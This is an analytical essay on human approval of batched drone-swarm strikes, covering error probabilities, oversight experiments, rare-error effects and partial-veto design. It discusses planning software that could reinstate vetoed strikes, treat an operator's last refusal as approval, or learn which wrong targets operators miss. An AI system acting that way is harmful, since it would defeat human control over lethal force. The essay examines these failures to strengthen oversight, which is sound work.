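These calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one target doesn't make a mistake about another more likely. At the opposite extreme, if the only possible fault were a misaligned camera with a 5 per cent chance of putting all twelve aim points in the wrong place, the chance of at least one error would be 5 per cent instead of 46. The average number of wrong strikes per batch would still be 0.6, but whenever the fault occurred, all twelve strikes would be wrong.

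A real batch probably falls between these two cases. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes every target wrong, and each target has a separate 4 per cent chance of being wrong. Each target is still wrong about 5 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one error is 39 per cent, somewhat lower than if all errors were independent. But about one batch in a hundred would be wrong throughout, which would practically never happen with independent errors.

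Bad weather is one cause of errors shared across a batch. Probasco reports that soldiers using Maven noticed its algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and fog over a valley would affect every picture taken there. Unsuitable training data is another cause. Büttner and colleagues found that detectors trained on other thermal datasets scored at most 0.31 on realistic rescue images, on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, while the best detector trained on their own mountain pictures scored 0.55. If a swarm's classifier has this problem, it affects every label in the batch.

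A database error can have the same effect. If one entry wrongly lists a depot as military, software may propose a strike on every lorry that leaves it. Old intelligence has a slightly different effect, making a mistake more likely for every target that depends on it.

The American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how outdated information can put the wrong target on a list, although it involved cruise missiles, not a swarm. The United States had once classified the site as a naval facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and flagged them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials ignored repeated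 warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence behind the Iranian targets. When a whole list depends on old information, reviewers need to check how old it is, and they cannot do that by looking more closely at target markers on a screen.

A reviewer should therefore ask which sensor, classifier and database each target depends on. In ten seconds, the reviewer could compare the camera's view with a known landmark and might find a fault that affects all twelve strikes.

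### Opening some of the files

An operator who can't examine all twelve files may open four. If exactly one file is wrong and the operator picks at random, the chance of opening it is one in three. In the invented case, two of the three problems, the civilian lorry and the occupied house, might be visible in the files. Four random picks have a 58 per cent chance of including at least one of those two files, but only a 9 per cent chance of including both. Finding one problem may also make the other easier to miss. Rhodes and colleagues cite research in which people who had found one conspicuous object often overlooked a less conspicuous one.

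The operator may also miss an error in a file they open. If they notice two in three such errors, the chance of catching a single wrong file falls from 33 to 22 per cent.

An operator with 60 seconds to review twelve files can open four for 15 seconds each or skim all twelve for five seconds each. Opening four at random catches at most a third of the errors on average, so skimming is better if a five-second look catches more than a third. If five seconds is too short to notice anything, the operator should open fewer files, but then needs a better way to choose them than chance.

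The software could use the classifier's confidence scores to put the least certain targets first. This works if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that labels with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose eight targets have a confidence of 98.5 per cent and four have 88 per cent. The average error rate is still 5 per cent, but the four doubtful targets account for 80 per cent of the expected errors. If one file is wrong, an operator who opens those four has about a four-in-five chance of reaching it, compared with one in three for four files chosen at random.

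The ranking does harm if the classifier is confidently wrong. If it gives the civilian lorry, Target 7, a score of 99 per cent, the lorry goes to the bottom of the list and the operator's chance of opening its file falls from one in three to zero. The strike on the school in Minab was presumably this kind of error. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders said that reviewers would normally have looked at the targets again in the last day or two before the strike, and sent any with anomalies for closer analysis. Reviewers have no reason to send a site for closer analysis if everyone takes it for an established military compound. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, which reported that an unreleased Pentagon review also blamed overreliance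 on AI, along with outdated imagery and staff cuts.

A designer can reduce this danger by reserving one of the four inspections for a target chosen at random from those the software rates as safe. If the software has confidently misclassified one of nine such targets, this inspection has an 11 per cent chance of finding the mistake. That chance is small for a single batch, but inspections over hundreds of batches would show whether the scores are reliable. The ranking should also use more than the classifier's confidence, which does not account for the occupied house beside target 9.

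### What batching saves

Batching can also give each target more attention. If an operator approves twelve strikes separately and takes five seconds to find each location on the map, finding them all takes a minute. With the whole batch on one map, this might take ten or fifteen seconds, leaving the rest of the minute for examining the evidence. In military work the overhead can be enormous. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software, people spent about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and 97 per cent on gathering the data. A Pentagon official quoted by CSIS said that one system now does what previously took eight or nine. Cukor's percentages are surely rough, but if they are anywhere near right, even a modest cut in gathering time would multiply the time for analysis. Each target benefits only if the force doesn't use all the saved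 time to strike more targets.

Putting similar targets side by side should help too. Research cited by Rhodes and colleagues found that people search more accurately for similar objects than for dissimilar ones. In their own experiment, the median time between selections in the same image was about a second. A lorry with a long pipe on its back may be easier to tell from a launcher when it is shown beside four real launchers than when it is shown alone. Earlier medical studies offer some support, having found that reading mammograms in uninterrupted batches reduced the number of women called back without reducing the number of cancers found. However, a row of real launchers could lead the operator to expect another.

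A common display can also show problems that don't appear in any single file. An operator who sees the strikes one at a time may not notice that two drones are heading for the same vehicle, or that drone 11 will cross the village before anyone knows whether strike 10 worked.

These are good arguments for showing the strikes together, but the operator could see all twelve on one map and still accept or reject each one. That might add ten or fifteen seconds of button-pressing. Separate buttons don't guarantee scrutiny, though. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

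### Setting a maximum batch size

Breast screening offers a precedent for calculating a limit. According to *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), European guidelines recommended a maximum of 120 readings, based on 20 to 30 seconds per reading and a decline in readers' performance after 30 to 40 minutes. The method is sensible, but the recommendation rested mainly on expert opinion.

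For a swarm, the equivalent limit is the usable time divided by the time needed to examine one target properly. With 45 usable seconds and ten seconds per target, the maximum is four targets. The person setting the limit needs both figures from tests with the intended operators and realistic targets, including difficult ones. They also need to know how many batches the operator will face in a row. In Norwegian data on 2.9 million readings, Backmann and colleagues found that the median time per reading fell from 35 seconds at the tenth position in a batch to 23 at the 150th, and readers became slightly less likely to detect cancer.

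The time limit shows only whether the operator can look at every target. To estimate how many bad strikes will get through, the reviewer also needs the error rate after earlier checks, any faults that could affect several targets at once, and the share of errors that operators catch in the time available. Suppose the error rate is 5 per cent, the errors are independent and the operator can remove any bad strike. If operators catch 60 per cent of errors in ten seconds per target, a batch of four has an 8 per cent chance of still containing at least one wrong strike. If they catch only 30 per cent in five seconds, a batch of twelve has a 35 per cent chance. The batch is three times as large, but the risk is more than four times as high because the operator also catches fewer errors per target. Somebody with authority over the operation must then decide what risk is acceptable, and a batch that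 could hit an occupied house needs a stricter limit than one aimed at ships in open water.

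## What experiments show about approving plans as a whole

Only experiments can show what share of errors operators catch, because it can't be calculated from the batch size and the time available. In the experiments closest to batched approval, pilots, naval planners or students accepted a plan with several parts. None of them released a dozen weapons with one button, and the experimenters mostly measured the quality of the plan rather than whether anyone caught a wrong target. The results still show a good deal about what people notice when they are responsible for a whole plan at once.

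### Pilots who agreed to more than they noticed

An airline pilot faces a small version of this problem when an air traffic controller sends a clearance, an instruction that may combine several goals, such as an altitude to reach and a speed to keep. The flight-deck automation works out how to meet them. In the mode researchers call "management by consent", the pilot gives one approval that covers all the goals and the automation's way of meeting them.

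In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances. Each scenario contained a different conflict. Either the clearance itself combined incompatible goals, or the automation carried out a sound clearance inappropriately. The experimenters also varied the time pressure and display design.

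The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly when the conflict came from how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute these failures to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

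A swarm's software can also do more than the operator expects. Suppose that drone 4 fails after the approval and the software sends drone 11 to take over its target, by a route that crosses the village. An operator who had studied all twelve targets would not have approved this change, and may have had no reason to ask whether the software could make it. The pilots' results suggest that operators will be worse at foreseeing such changes than at spotting two strikes that plainly conflict on the screen. Operators need to see what the software may change after the approval, which more pictures of the targets wouldn't show them.

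The pilots were trained professionals using equipment they knew, so their mistakes are hard to blame on inexperience. They may even have done better in the experiment than they would in ordinary flying, where most clearances are fine. A pilot who found a conflict in each of the first few descents had good reason to look for one in the next.

The experiment shows that asking people for consent does not ensure that they understand what they consent to. But each pilot flew only one aircraft, and none had to decide whether an object was a launcher or a lorry. The experiment also did not compare one consent for a whole clearance with a separate consent for each goal, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from bundling the goals.

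### Tomahawk plans, in detail and in summary

Planners of Tomahawk cruise missile strikes work on something more like a batch. They match missiles on ships and submarines to a list of missions prepared in advance. Each missile needs the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission, and some valid pairings are better than others. Changing one pairing can use up a missile that another mission needs, so planners have to consider the whole set.

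Cummings and Bruni (2010), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, compared three ways of dividing such work between a person and software. Twenty US Navy personnel tried the interfaces:

- On the first, planners matched missiles to missions by hand, using tables of raw data. The software sorted the tables and pointed out incompatible pairs, but did little else.
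- The second kept the tables and added a function called Automatch, which computed a set of matches. Planners chose and ranked the criteria for the search, and could then keep the result, change it by hand or search again.
- The third replaced the tables with graphics. Planners could choose from only a few criteria, and could explore the computed solution but not the data behind it.

Performance did not differ significantly between the first two interfaces (*p* = 0.119), but it was significantly worse on the third than on either of them. Planners also needed fewer steps with Automatch than by hand. Letting software compute the whole set therefore did no measurable harm as long as planners could inspect and change individual matches.

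In all three versions of the interface, only the planner could approve the final plan. A weapons reviewer who asked only whether a human had to consent would have rated all three the same, although planners did worse with one of them. To find the difference, the reviewer would also have had to ask what the planner could see and change before consenting.

The third interface gave planners a summary view and less control over the search, so either change could have caused the poor results. Across several measures, Cummings and Bruni found no clearly dominant interface, and they recommend weighing workload against performance for each use. They measured performance by the quality of the matches. Someone else had already chosen the targets, so the experiment could not show whether the tables would help a planner notice a civilian lorry among them.

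### Ninety seconds to redo a plan

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues used similar Tomahawk software to study what people do when time runs short. The Navy planners' task had not been urgent on the scale of seconds. The study analysed results from 16 participants, most of them from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each worked through two scenarios with a five-minute limit and more missions than missiles. In one scenario, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan.

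Participants could match missiles by hand or have the software compute a full set of matches. The computed set always met the strict rules about warheads and navigation equipment, but it usually wasn't the best possible. The odds of using the software were twice as high in the scenario with the late change (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance did not fall significantly. Using the software more may have made up for the lost time, or the pressure may have been too mild to affect performance.

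Participants worked in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Some refused to use an algorithm they didn't know and that the instructions called imperfect. To the experimenters, these people seemed to struggle most when the priorities were reversed. Several said afterwards that they should have used the algorithm after the new orders, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The participant with the best score in the scenario with the late change trusted the algorithm, accepted its plan as good enough, and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles.

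One participant's score is weak evidence, but the method deserves attention from anyone designing a strike interface. The participant accepted nearly the whole batch and put the remaining effort into the part that could be improved, which is impossible with a single button for the whole batch.

Ninety seconds is also more generous than it sounds, because the participants had already spent three and a half minutes with the same missiles and missions before the orders changed. The swarm operator in the invented case may be seeing all twelve targets for the first time. Earlier research reviewed by Boussemart and colleagues found that people short of time work faster, give more attention to what seems important, or ignore some of the information. An operator who ignores information presses the same button as one who has looked at everything, so the approval alone doesn't show how much the operator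 checked.

### Whole schedules for four vehicles

A series of experiments at MIT comes closest to a swarm operator's job. One person supervised four simulated vehicles: a helicopter-type drone, a fixed-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. The vehicles had to search an area for moving targets, track the ones they found and destroy the hostile ones. Every so often the software offered a better schedule, turning a button green and playing a sound to alert the operator. The operator could accept the new schedule, modify it or keep the current one.

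The operator approved a list of tasks, and the vehicles divided them by bidding, with each task going to the highest bidder. The vehicles could later swap tasks without asking the operator, so one approval could cover many tasks and still leave room for re-planning. Before any weapon launch, the operator still had to classify the target as hostile and then approve the launch separately, whatever the schedule contained.

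The display for comparing schedules summarised the current, proposed and modified schedules as three shapes. The more colour a shape contained, the more area the vehicles would search and the more tasks they would do. Operators could drag a missing task into the schedule, and it popped back out if the software could not fit it in, so they could quickly test a change before committing to it. But they could also choose the shape with the most colour without learning much about the tasks in that schedule.

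In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested three rates of prompting operators to replan. Frequent replanning could overload the operators and lower the whole system's performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own schedule increased their workload and got worse performance from the vehicles.

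*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. The 31 participants had about half an hour of training, then three ten-minute sessions in which the software prompted them to consider new schedules every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Only nine consistently did so, as their instructions required. The other 22 ignored some or all of the prompts.

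The nine operators disagreed with about 30 per cent of the schedules and modified them slightly. To measure the effect of these changes, the experimenters had another operator run 27 sessions while accepting every schedule unchanged. The nine found more targets than this operator at every rate of prompting, by more than 20 per cent and up to 50 per cent. They also covered up to 30 per cent more area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but the difference was not significant when prompts came every two minutes.

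This is weaker evidence for letting people change part of a plan than it looks, because the comparison favours the nine operators. The experimenters selected them afterwards from a group that had performed better than everyone else. The nine could also send vehicles to search places the software had neglected, which the operator who accepted everything never did. Some or all of the extra targets may have come from those searches rather than from the edits to the schedules.

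The human contribution also disappeared in the part of the mission nearest to a strike, where the nine and the operator who accepted everything destroyed similar proportions of the hostile targets. Cummings and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the armed drone followed any target marked hostile until the operator gave the order, and software does this kind of task well. A weapons reviewer can learn little about safety from this result, because the experimenters scored the destruction of hostile targets and did not report how often operators approved a launch against a friendly one.

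The accepting operator typically responded in less than half a second, which is a useful benchmark for reading the logs of a real system. If an operator approves twelve strikes half a second after they appear, and had no earlier chance to study them, the log is good evidence that the operator did not examine them.

### Who sets the pace

*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a follow-up in which 29 people had a dial that set how often the software offered a new schedule. They could choose any interval from one second to six minutes or turn the prompts off. Everyone did three 15-minute sessions, in which the dial started at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

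Participants used the dial in 62 per cent of the sessions, but its starting position still strongly influenced their settings. The median of the average interval was 30 seconds when the dial started at 30, 45 when it started at 45, and 93 when it started at 120. These were the same people doing similar missions, so their own preferences can't account for the difference. The sessions that started with more frequent prompts also produced significantly worse results.

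For a swarm, the interval between batches may matter as much as their size. On this evidence, whoever chooses the default largely sets the pace, because many operators won't slow a fast system down enough, even in a laboratory where they are in no danger. Giving operators the ability to slow the system down therefore doesn't fully resolve the worry about a fast default, though a developer might argue that it does.

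The participants in these experiments were mostly young, and only about a third of those in the follow-up had military experience, some of it as cadets. Experienced soldiers might manage the pace better, but the first experiment gives no reason to assume so. Its nine cooperative operators had no military experience and played more video games than average. Participants with military experience tended to view uncrewed vehicles negatively.

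### Grouping drones without grouping targets

One command can move hundreds of drones but concern only one place. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) had one operator supervise four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group searched for the best site within 500 metres, much as a bee colony looks for a nest, and then moved there. The operator helped the groups choose good sites and kept any two from settling on the same one.

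The experimenters compared a display that showed every drone with one that represented each group as a whole. The group display led to better results and narrowed the gap between more and less able operators. But Roundtree and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which abstract displays did worse when people had to steer a swarm to a place or keep it away from one. In a companion paper, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) also varied the software the drones used to reach a decision, and no single combination of software and display performed best.

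The main result supports a strike display that merges 200 drones into one symbol, since an operator choosing a site rarely needs to know where any one drone is. But the operators in this experiment still saw the candidate sites separately and made a decision about each move, so the result gives no support for merging twelve targets into one symbol. The Tomahawk planners also did worst with the interface that hid the data behind each match.

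### Why rare mistakes are easy to miss

In most of these experiments, the problems people had to find were common. A swarm operator may approve dozens of batches with nothing wrong before a civilian lorry appears in one, and the lorry is easier to miss because it is so rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching pictures for an item miss it more often when it seldom appears. People who almost never find anything learn to stop looking sooner. The experiment was not about weapons, but airport screeners and radiologists face the same difficulty, since almost every bag is harmless and almost every mammogram is normal.

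The effect weakens a common argument for automation with human oversight, which is that a better classifier makes fewer mistakes and the operator catches most of the rest. In an invented example, a classifier is wrong about 10 per cent of targets and the operator catches 90 per cent of the errors, so errors on 1 per cent of all targets get through. If engineers cut the classifier's error rate to 1 per cent and the operator still caught 90 per cent of errors, only 0.1 per cent would get through. If the operator caught only 70 per cent because errors had become so rare, 0.3 per cent would. A tenfold reduction in the classifier's errors could therefore reduce the errors that get through only about threefold. The better classifier would still be worth having, but a developer who assumed the operator still caught 90 per cent would estimate the remaining risk at a third of its true level.

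Batching could reduce this effect. If 1 per cent of targets are wrong, about 11 per cent of twelve-target batches contain at least one error, by the earlier calculation. An operator who treats the batch as a single search for anything wrong would therefore encounter errors in a larger share of searches and might stay more alert. Treating it as twelve quick searches would bring no such benefit. Which approach operators take probably depends on the display and the training, and none of these experiments tested this.

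### Looking at items together and deciding on them together

Breast screening seems at first to contradict these findings. Cancers are rare among the women screened, yet reading mammograms in uninterrupted batches appeared to help. Burnside and colleagues (2005) found fewer call-backs with batch reading, as mentioned earlier. A developer might take this as evidence that people judge better in batches and that swarm operators should too.

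But the radiologists who read cases in batches still decided separately whether to call back each woman. Uninterrupted reading plausibly helps because it keeps the reader's attention on one kind of task and makes it easier to apply the same standard throughout. A swarm operator could get the same benefit by reviewing twelve similar targets in a row and deciding on each one separately.

| | How the person looks | How the person answers | What a doubt about item 7 leads to |
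|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case-by-case work | One item at a time, between other tasks | Once per item | Rejecting item 7 |
| Batch review | All items in one sitting | Once per item | Rejecting item 7 |
| Batch decision | All items in one sitting | Once for all | Rejecting everything or accepting item 7 |

The bottom row changes how strong a doubt has to be before anyone acts on it. Suppose the operator thinks there is a probability *p* that target 7 is wrong and is certain about the rest. Let *v* be the cost of giving up a sound strike and *c* the cost of carrying out a wrong one. An operator who can reject target 7 alone, and who simply weighs these costs, will do so when

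*pc* > (1 − *p*)*v*, which is the same as *p* > *v* / (*v* + *c*).

If the only way to reject target 7 is to reject all *N* strikes, the operator also gives up the other *N* − 1, so the condition becomes

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*v* + (*N* − 1)*v*, which is the same as *p* > *Nv* / (*v* + *c*).

When an operator doubts only one target, rejecting a batch of *N* strikes requires *N* times as much doubt as rejecting that target alone. If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as the loss of a sound one, an operator with separate buttons rejects target 7 when its chance of error exceeds 5 per cent. With one button for twelve strikes, the threshold is 60 per cent. With one button for twenty, it reaches 100 per cent, so this operator would never reject the batch, even when certain that one target was wrong.

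Real operators don't calculate like this, and the law does not allow them to strike an evidently civilian lorry even if the other eleven targets are sound. The formula describes the pressure the button creates. It also suggests that good eyesight and care are not enough, since two operators with the same doubt about target 7 would act differently depending on the controls in front of them. An operator who has learned that small doubts never change the outcome may well stop looking for them.

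The findings on mammograms and on rare items are compatible. Uninterrupted review can improve each judgement, while the rarity of what reviewers are looking for makes each judgement worse, and both effects are present in breast screening. Neither finding comes from a setting where one answer covered the whole batch. A developer who cites the mammogram results to support a single button for twelve strikes is relying on people who gave a separate answer for each case.

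### The missing measurement

The obvious experiment would be to hide one wrong target in batches of different sizes and count how often operators object, but none of the experiments described here did this. The MIT team varied how often schedules arrived, but did not test the number of items in a schedule. The Tomahawk researchers varied the interface and time pressure, and Olson and Sarter varied the type of conflict, time pressure and the display. None of them compared giving one answer for a whole set with giving separate answers for the same items in the same amount of time.

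The catch rates of 60 per cent for a batch of four and 30 per cent for a batch of twelve, used earlier to calculate risk, were therefore assumptions. The true rate might fall gradually as the batch grows, or it might stay high up to five or six targets and then drop sharply, when operators stop examining each target and only glance at the map. If the drop is sharp, the limit on batch size can be set just below it, but if the decline is gradual, any limit is a compromise between speed and risk. A developer who proposes batches of twelve should be able to show which of these happens with the proposed interface, and how much the catch rate changes when operators can reject a single strike.

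## Removing one strike from a group: how partial vetoes work

A partial veto needs a control that removes one strike, which is the easier part, and software that doesn't add it back a moment later. Most published work on people changing a plan for several robots comes from search, rescue and assembly, so the comparison of strike designs here relies mostly on reasoning from the invented case of twelve strikes and 60 seconds rather than on test results.

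### Four designs for the same twelve strikes

With a single button, the operator can only approve or reject all the strikes together. The design's one merit is that the operator never has to work out how removing one strike would change a plan for twelve.

A partial veto lets the operator cross out target 7 and release the other eleven. In consent mode, the operator must then press the approval button. In exception mode, crossing out the target is enough, and the other strikes go ahead when the veto window closes. If the screen asks "Are you sure?" and the window closes before the operator answers, the software may treat the unconfirmed veto as no veto and strike target 7. It is safer if the first tap takes effect at once and the operator can reverse it.

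A designer can also divide the twelve strikes into, say, three groups of four with a button each. How much this helps depends on how the software groups the targets. If it groups them by the evidence behind them, the operator can quickly approve the well-examined ones and spend the time on the rest. If it groups them by location, the lorry may share a button with three real launchers, and the operator must again approve or reject all four together. The order of the groups also matters, since the operator is least likely to reach the last one.

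Finally, the operator could hold a doubtful strike and release the others. Holding suits target 9, where a smaller warhead may be the right choice, and strike 11, which nobody can judge until strike 10 is over. But the designer has to decide what happens if the operator then does nothing about the held strike. If exception mode still applies, the strike goes ahead when a second countdown ends, so the operator has only postponed it. A hold should therefore switch that strike to consent mode, whichever mode the rest of the batch uses.

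| Design | Response to a doubt about target 7 | Silence in consent mode | Silence in exception mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Stop all twelve strikes | No strike goes ahead | All twelve go ahead |
| Cross out single strikes | Stop strike 7 | No strike goes ahead | Every strike not yet crossed out goes ahead |
| Approve by subgroup | Stop the four strikes in its group | Groups without an answer do not go ahead | Groups without an answer go ahead |
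| Hold for later | Postpone strike 7 | No strike goes ahead | Strikes not on hold go ahead, and a held strike should wait for a yes |

*The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) cites a guideline from earlier research that operators perform better in exception mode than in consent mode, although exception mode only lets them veto. The veto's usefulness depends on what the operator has to give up to use it.

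### What a veto costs the operator

If a sound strike has a value of 1 and a wrongful one has a value of −20, an operator who can stop strike 7 alone should do so once the chance that it is wrongful exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If stopping it means losing all twelve strikes, the formula given earlier puts the threshold at 12/21, or about 57 per cent.

An operator who thinks the lorry is as likely to be civilian as military would therefore approve all twelve strikes. On average, this is worse than crossing out target 7 by the value of 9.5 sound strikes.

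The gap shrinks if the operator can reject the batch and quickly restore the other eleven strikes. The veto then loses only the targets that escape before the strikes are restored. If a share *d* of the eleven escapes, the threshold is (1 + 11*d*)/21.

| What the operator gives up to stop strike 7 | Doubt needed |
|---|---|
| Strike 7 only | 5% |
| Strike 7, and a tenth of the others through delay | 10% |
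| A subgroup of four, including strike 7 | 19% |
| Strike 7, and half of the others through delay | 31% |
| All twelve strikes | 57% |

The calculation assumes that every sound strike is worth the same, that the operator doubts only target 7, and that removing one strike doesn't change the value of the others. It also assumes that the operator weighs the options calmly under time pressure. Doubts about several targets add up, so 30 per cent doubt about each of two targets would be enough to reject the whole batch. The figure of 20 is invented, and a higher one would lower every threshold. The thresholds describe the pressure that the button creates, not what the law permits.

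Holding a strike has an even smaller downside. Suppose a second look would settle the doubt about a target, but the target has a 10 per cent chance of escaping in the meantime. With the same values as before, holding is better than approving once the doubt exceeds about 0.5 per cent. Nearly every target in a batch may be that doubtful, so operators who can hold strikes freely may hold most of them and face a long queue a minute later.

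Quick resubmission is a reasonable substitute for a partial veto only if the same eleven strikes come back. If the software computes a new plan, the operator has to read it from the start. In *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues describe this problem in software that assigns jobs to rescue workers, who may refuse them. Replanning after every refusal takes a lot of computing, and the workers may refuse the new plan too.

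The proposed remedy is a planner that predicts refusals and assigns a penalty to each one. It also limits how many times each worker can refuse at any one decision, and in the simulations that limit was three. Once everyone has reached the limit, the planned action goes ahead. This makes some sense when casualties are waiting, but a strike system with the same rule would treat the operator's final refusal as approval. A weapons reviewer should make sure that no such limit exists.

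In a small pilot with one run of eight people for each planner, people refused eight times under the ordinary planner and never under the predictive one. In earlier trials, people had refused mainly when a plan split up their team or paired them with someone far away, so fewer refusals probably meant better plans. The same method would be risky for strikes, because a planner that learns to avoid vetoes might propose better targets, but it might also learn which bad targets operators fail to notice.

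### What the software does with a freed drone

When the operator removes target 7, the drone assigned to it is still armed and airborne but has no task. Planning software is designed to give idle drones new tasks, so removing one target can change assignments throughout the plan.

Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues studied this in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, with 40 participants who worked in pairs to search an area with six simulated drones. The operator in charge of planning could give one drone a different task, and the software then reassigned the others around that choice. If drones A, B and C are heading for three different points and the operator sends A to B's point, B needs a new destination and C may get one too. Participants sometimes disagreed with how the software reassigned the other drones and rearranged them by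 hand. One described watching the next allocation "from the corner of my eye, just to make sure".

They had time to do that, since with the software's help they made about five manual assignments in a run of up to ten minutes. The strike operator has one minute, and a poor reassignment could kill people, whereas in a search it usually wastes a few minutes of flying. An operator who crosses out the lorry may believe the other eleven strikes are unchanged, when the software has changed several of them or added a target that nobody has examined.

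The software may also treat a veto as a request to reassign the strike, and so send another drone to destroy the lorry. In the assembly work described in *A Task Allocation Framework for Human Multi-Robot Collaborative Settings* (2022), a person asked not to do the next job, to reduce their load, and the software drew up a new plan. In a workshop, the job still needs doing, so refusing it normally means that somebody else should take it.

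An experiment with larger groups shows how a veto can be too narrow. In *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020), 28 operators supervised four simulated groups of 200 drones, each group looking for the best site to move to. An operator could order a group to abandon a site, and the group would then ignore that site and choose another. The groups' search areas overlapped, but each order applied to only one group, so it didn't rule the site out for the other three. Operators also couldn't rule out a site before the group had begun to favour it, and once a group reached a decision, the interface cleared the earlier orders to that group from the list.

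A veto on a strike should apply to the target itself, for every drone and every later batch, until an authorised person lifts it. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) distinguishes ordering a drone to do something, such as return home, from changing what it has permission to do. If drone 7 has been assigned to strike a lorry, for example, recalling it protects the lorry only from that drone, while withdrawing permission to strike the lorry protects it from the whole swarm.

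A lasting veto is harder to maintain on a moving object. If the lorry drives under trees and the drones lose track of it, the software may mistake it for a new vehicle when it comes out and propose it again in the next batch.

The software may have no record of why the operator objected to a strike. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience* (2021), participants revised plans for several drones after receiving new intelligence. In one task, a drone was out of service and a target had turned out to be friendly. In another, the update concerned fog, but the planning software had no concept of fog, so participants couldn't just tell it to avoid foggy areas. Similarly, a strike operator may remove target 7, a lorry, after recognising its load as drainpipes, while the software records only the removal. It may then propose the next lorry carrying the same pipes.

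### Linked strikes

Strikes 10 and 11 do not fit the assumption that removing one strike leaves the value of the others unchanged. Drone 11 has to cross a village, which is acceptable only if strike 10 has destroyed the anti-aircraft gun. If the operator removes strike 10 because a bus has parked beside the gun, strike 11 is no longer justified either. If the screen shows the twelve strikes as unconnected symbols, nothing reminds the operator of this, and drone 11 flies over the houses within range of a working gun.

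Drone 11 can meet a surviving gun even if the operator doesn't veto strike 10. If strike 10 succeeds four times in five and the operator approves both strikes in advance, drone 11 will fly past a surviving gun one time in five unless it waits for the result. Drone 10 can't report the result if it carried the warhead into the gun, so another drone has to look. The designer must then decide whether software may declare the gun destroyed or a person has to. Software is faster, but a classifier that mistakes lorries for launchers could also mistake a damaged gun for a destroyed one.

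Vetoing a strike can also endanger civilians who are nowhere near its target. If strike 4 was meant to block a road before strike 6, removing it lets buses keep driving towards target 6. Reassigning a drone can also increase the danger, even though the list of targets is shorter. If the software sends drone 7 to join the attack on target 9, two warheads will head for the building next to the occupied house, so the operator's earlier judgement about civilian harm there no longer holds.

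### Safeguards after a partial veto

The simplest safeguard is a rule that a veto may only remove strikes from the group. After the operator crosses out strike 7, the strikes not linked to it keep their drones, routes and timing, and any strike that depended on it goes on hold. Drone 7 flies home or circles until somebody gives it a new task. The drawback is a wasted sortie and, if the drone was built for a one-way flight, somebody also has to deal with an armed aircraft.

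*From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026) describes assembly robots that re-plan only when a person or an unexpected event changes the situation. The software then changes as little of the old plan as it can. Fewer changes leave the operator less to reread, but even one can be important, since an altered route may cross a village.

If the planner that proposes reusing drone 7 also enforces the rule on reuse, one software fault can defeat the safeguard. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box*, a manufacturer's account of its own approach, describes a separate layer that checks every proposed action against human authorisation and other limits before the machine carries it out. This is a good arrangement if the recorded authorisation is specific. The layer can block a substitution if the record reads "warehouse at this position, drone 3, before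 14:00", but would let almost anything through if it read "launchers in the valley".

If the operator vetoes a strike and then refuses the software's new plan, the software needs a safe plan to fall back on. In *Human-Robot Trust Integrated Task Allocation and Symbolic Motion planning* (2018), the system asks a human supervisor before reassigning robots, and if the supervisor refuses, the robots continue with the previous plan. After a partial veto, the previous plan still contains the vetoed strike. The strike software should instead fall back on the approved set without the vetoed strikes or anything that depended on them.

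If the commander wants to use drone 7 again, the new target should get a new approval, with its own evidence and its own time. Reviewing it takes attention. In the search experiment, when no drones dropped out, the operators in charge of planning rated their workload at 35.2 with the software's help and 28.9 without it. When drones did drop out, they rated it at 29.9 with help and 31.0 without. Ramchurn and colleagues found this interaction statistically significant, which suggests that checking a machine's plans can be more tiring than making one's own when nothing goes wrong.

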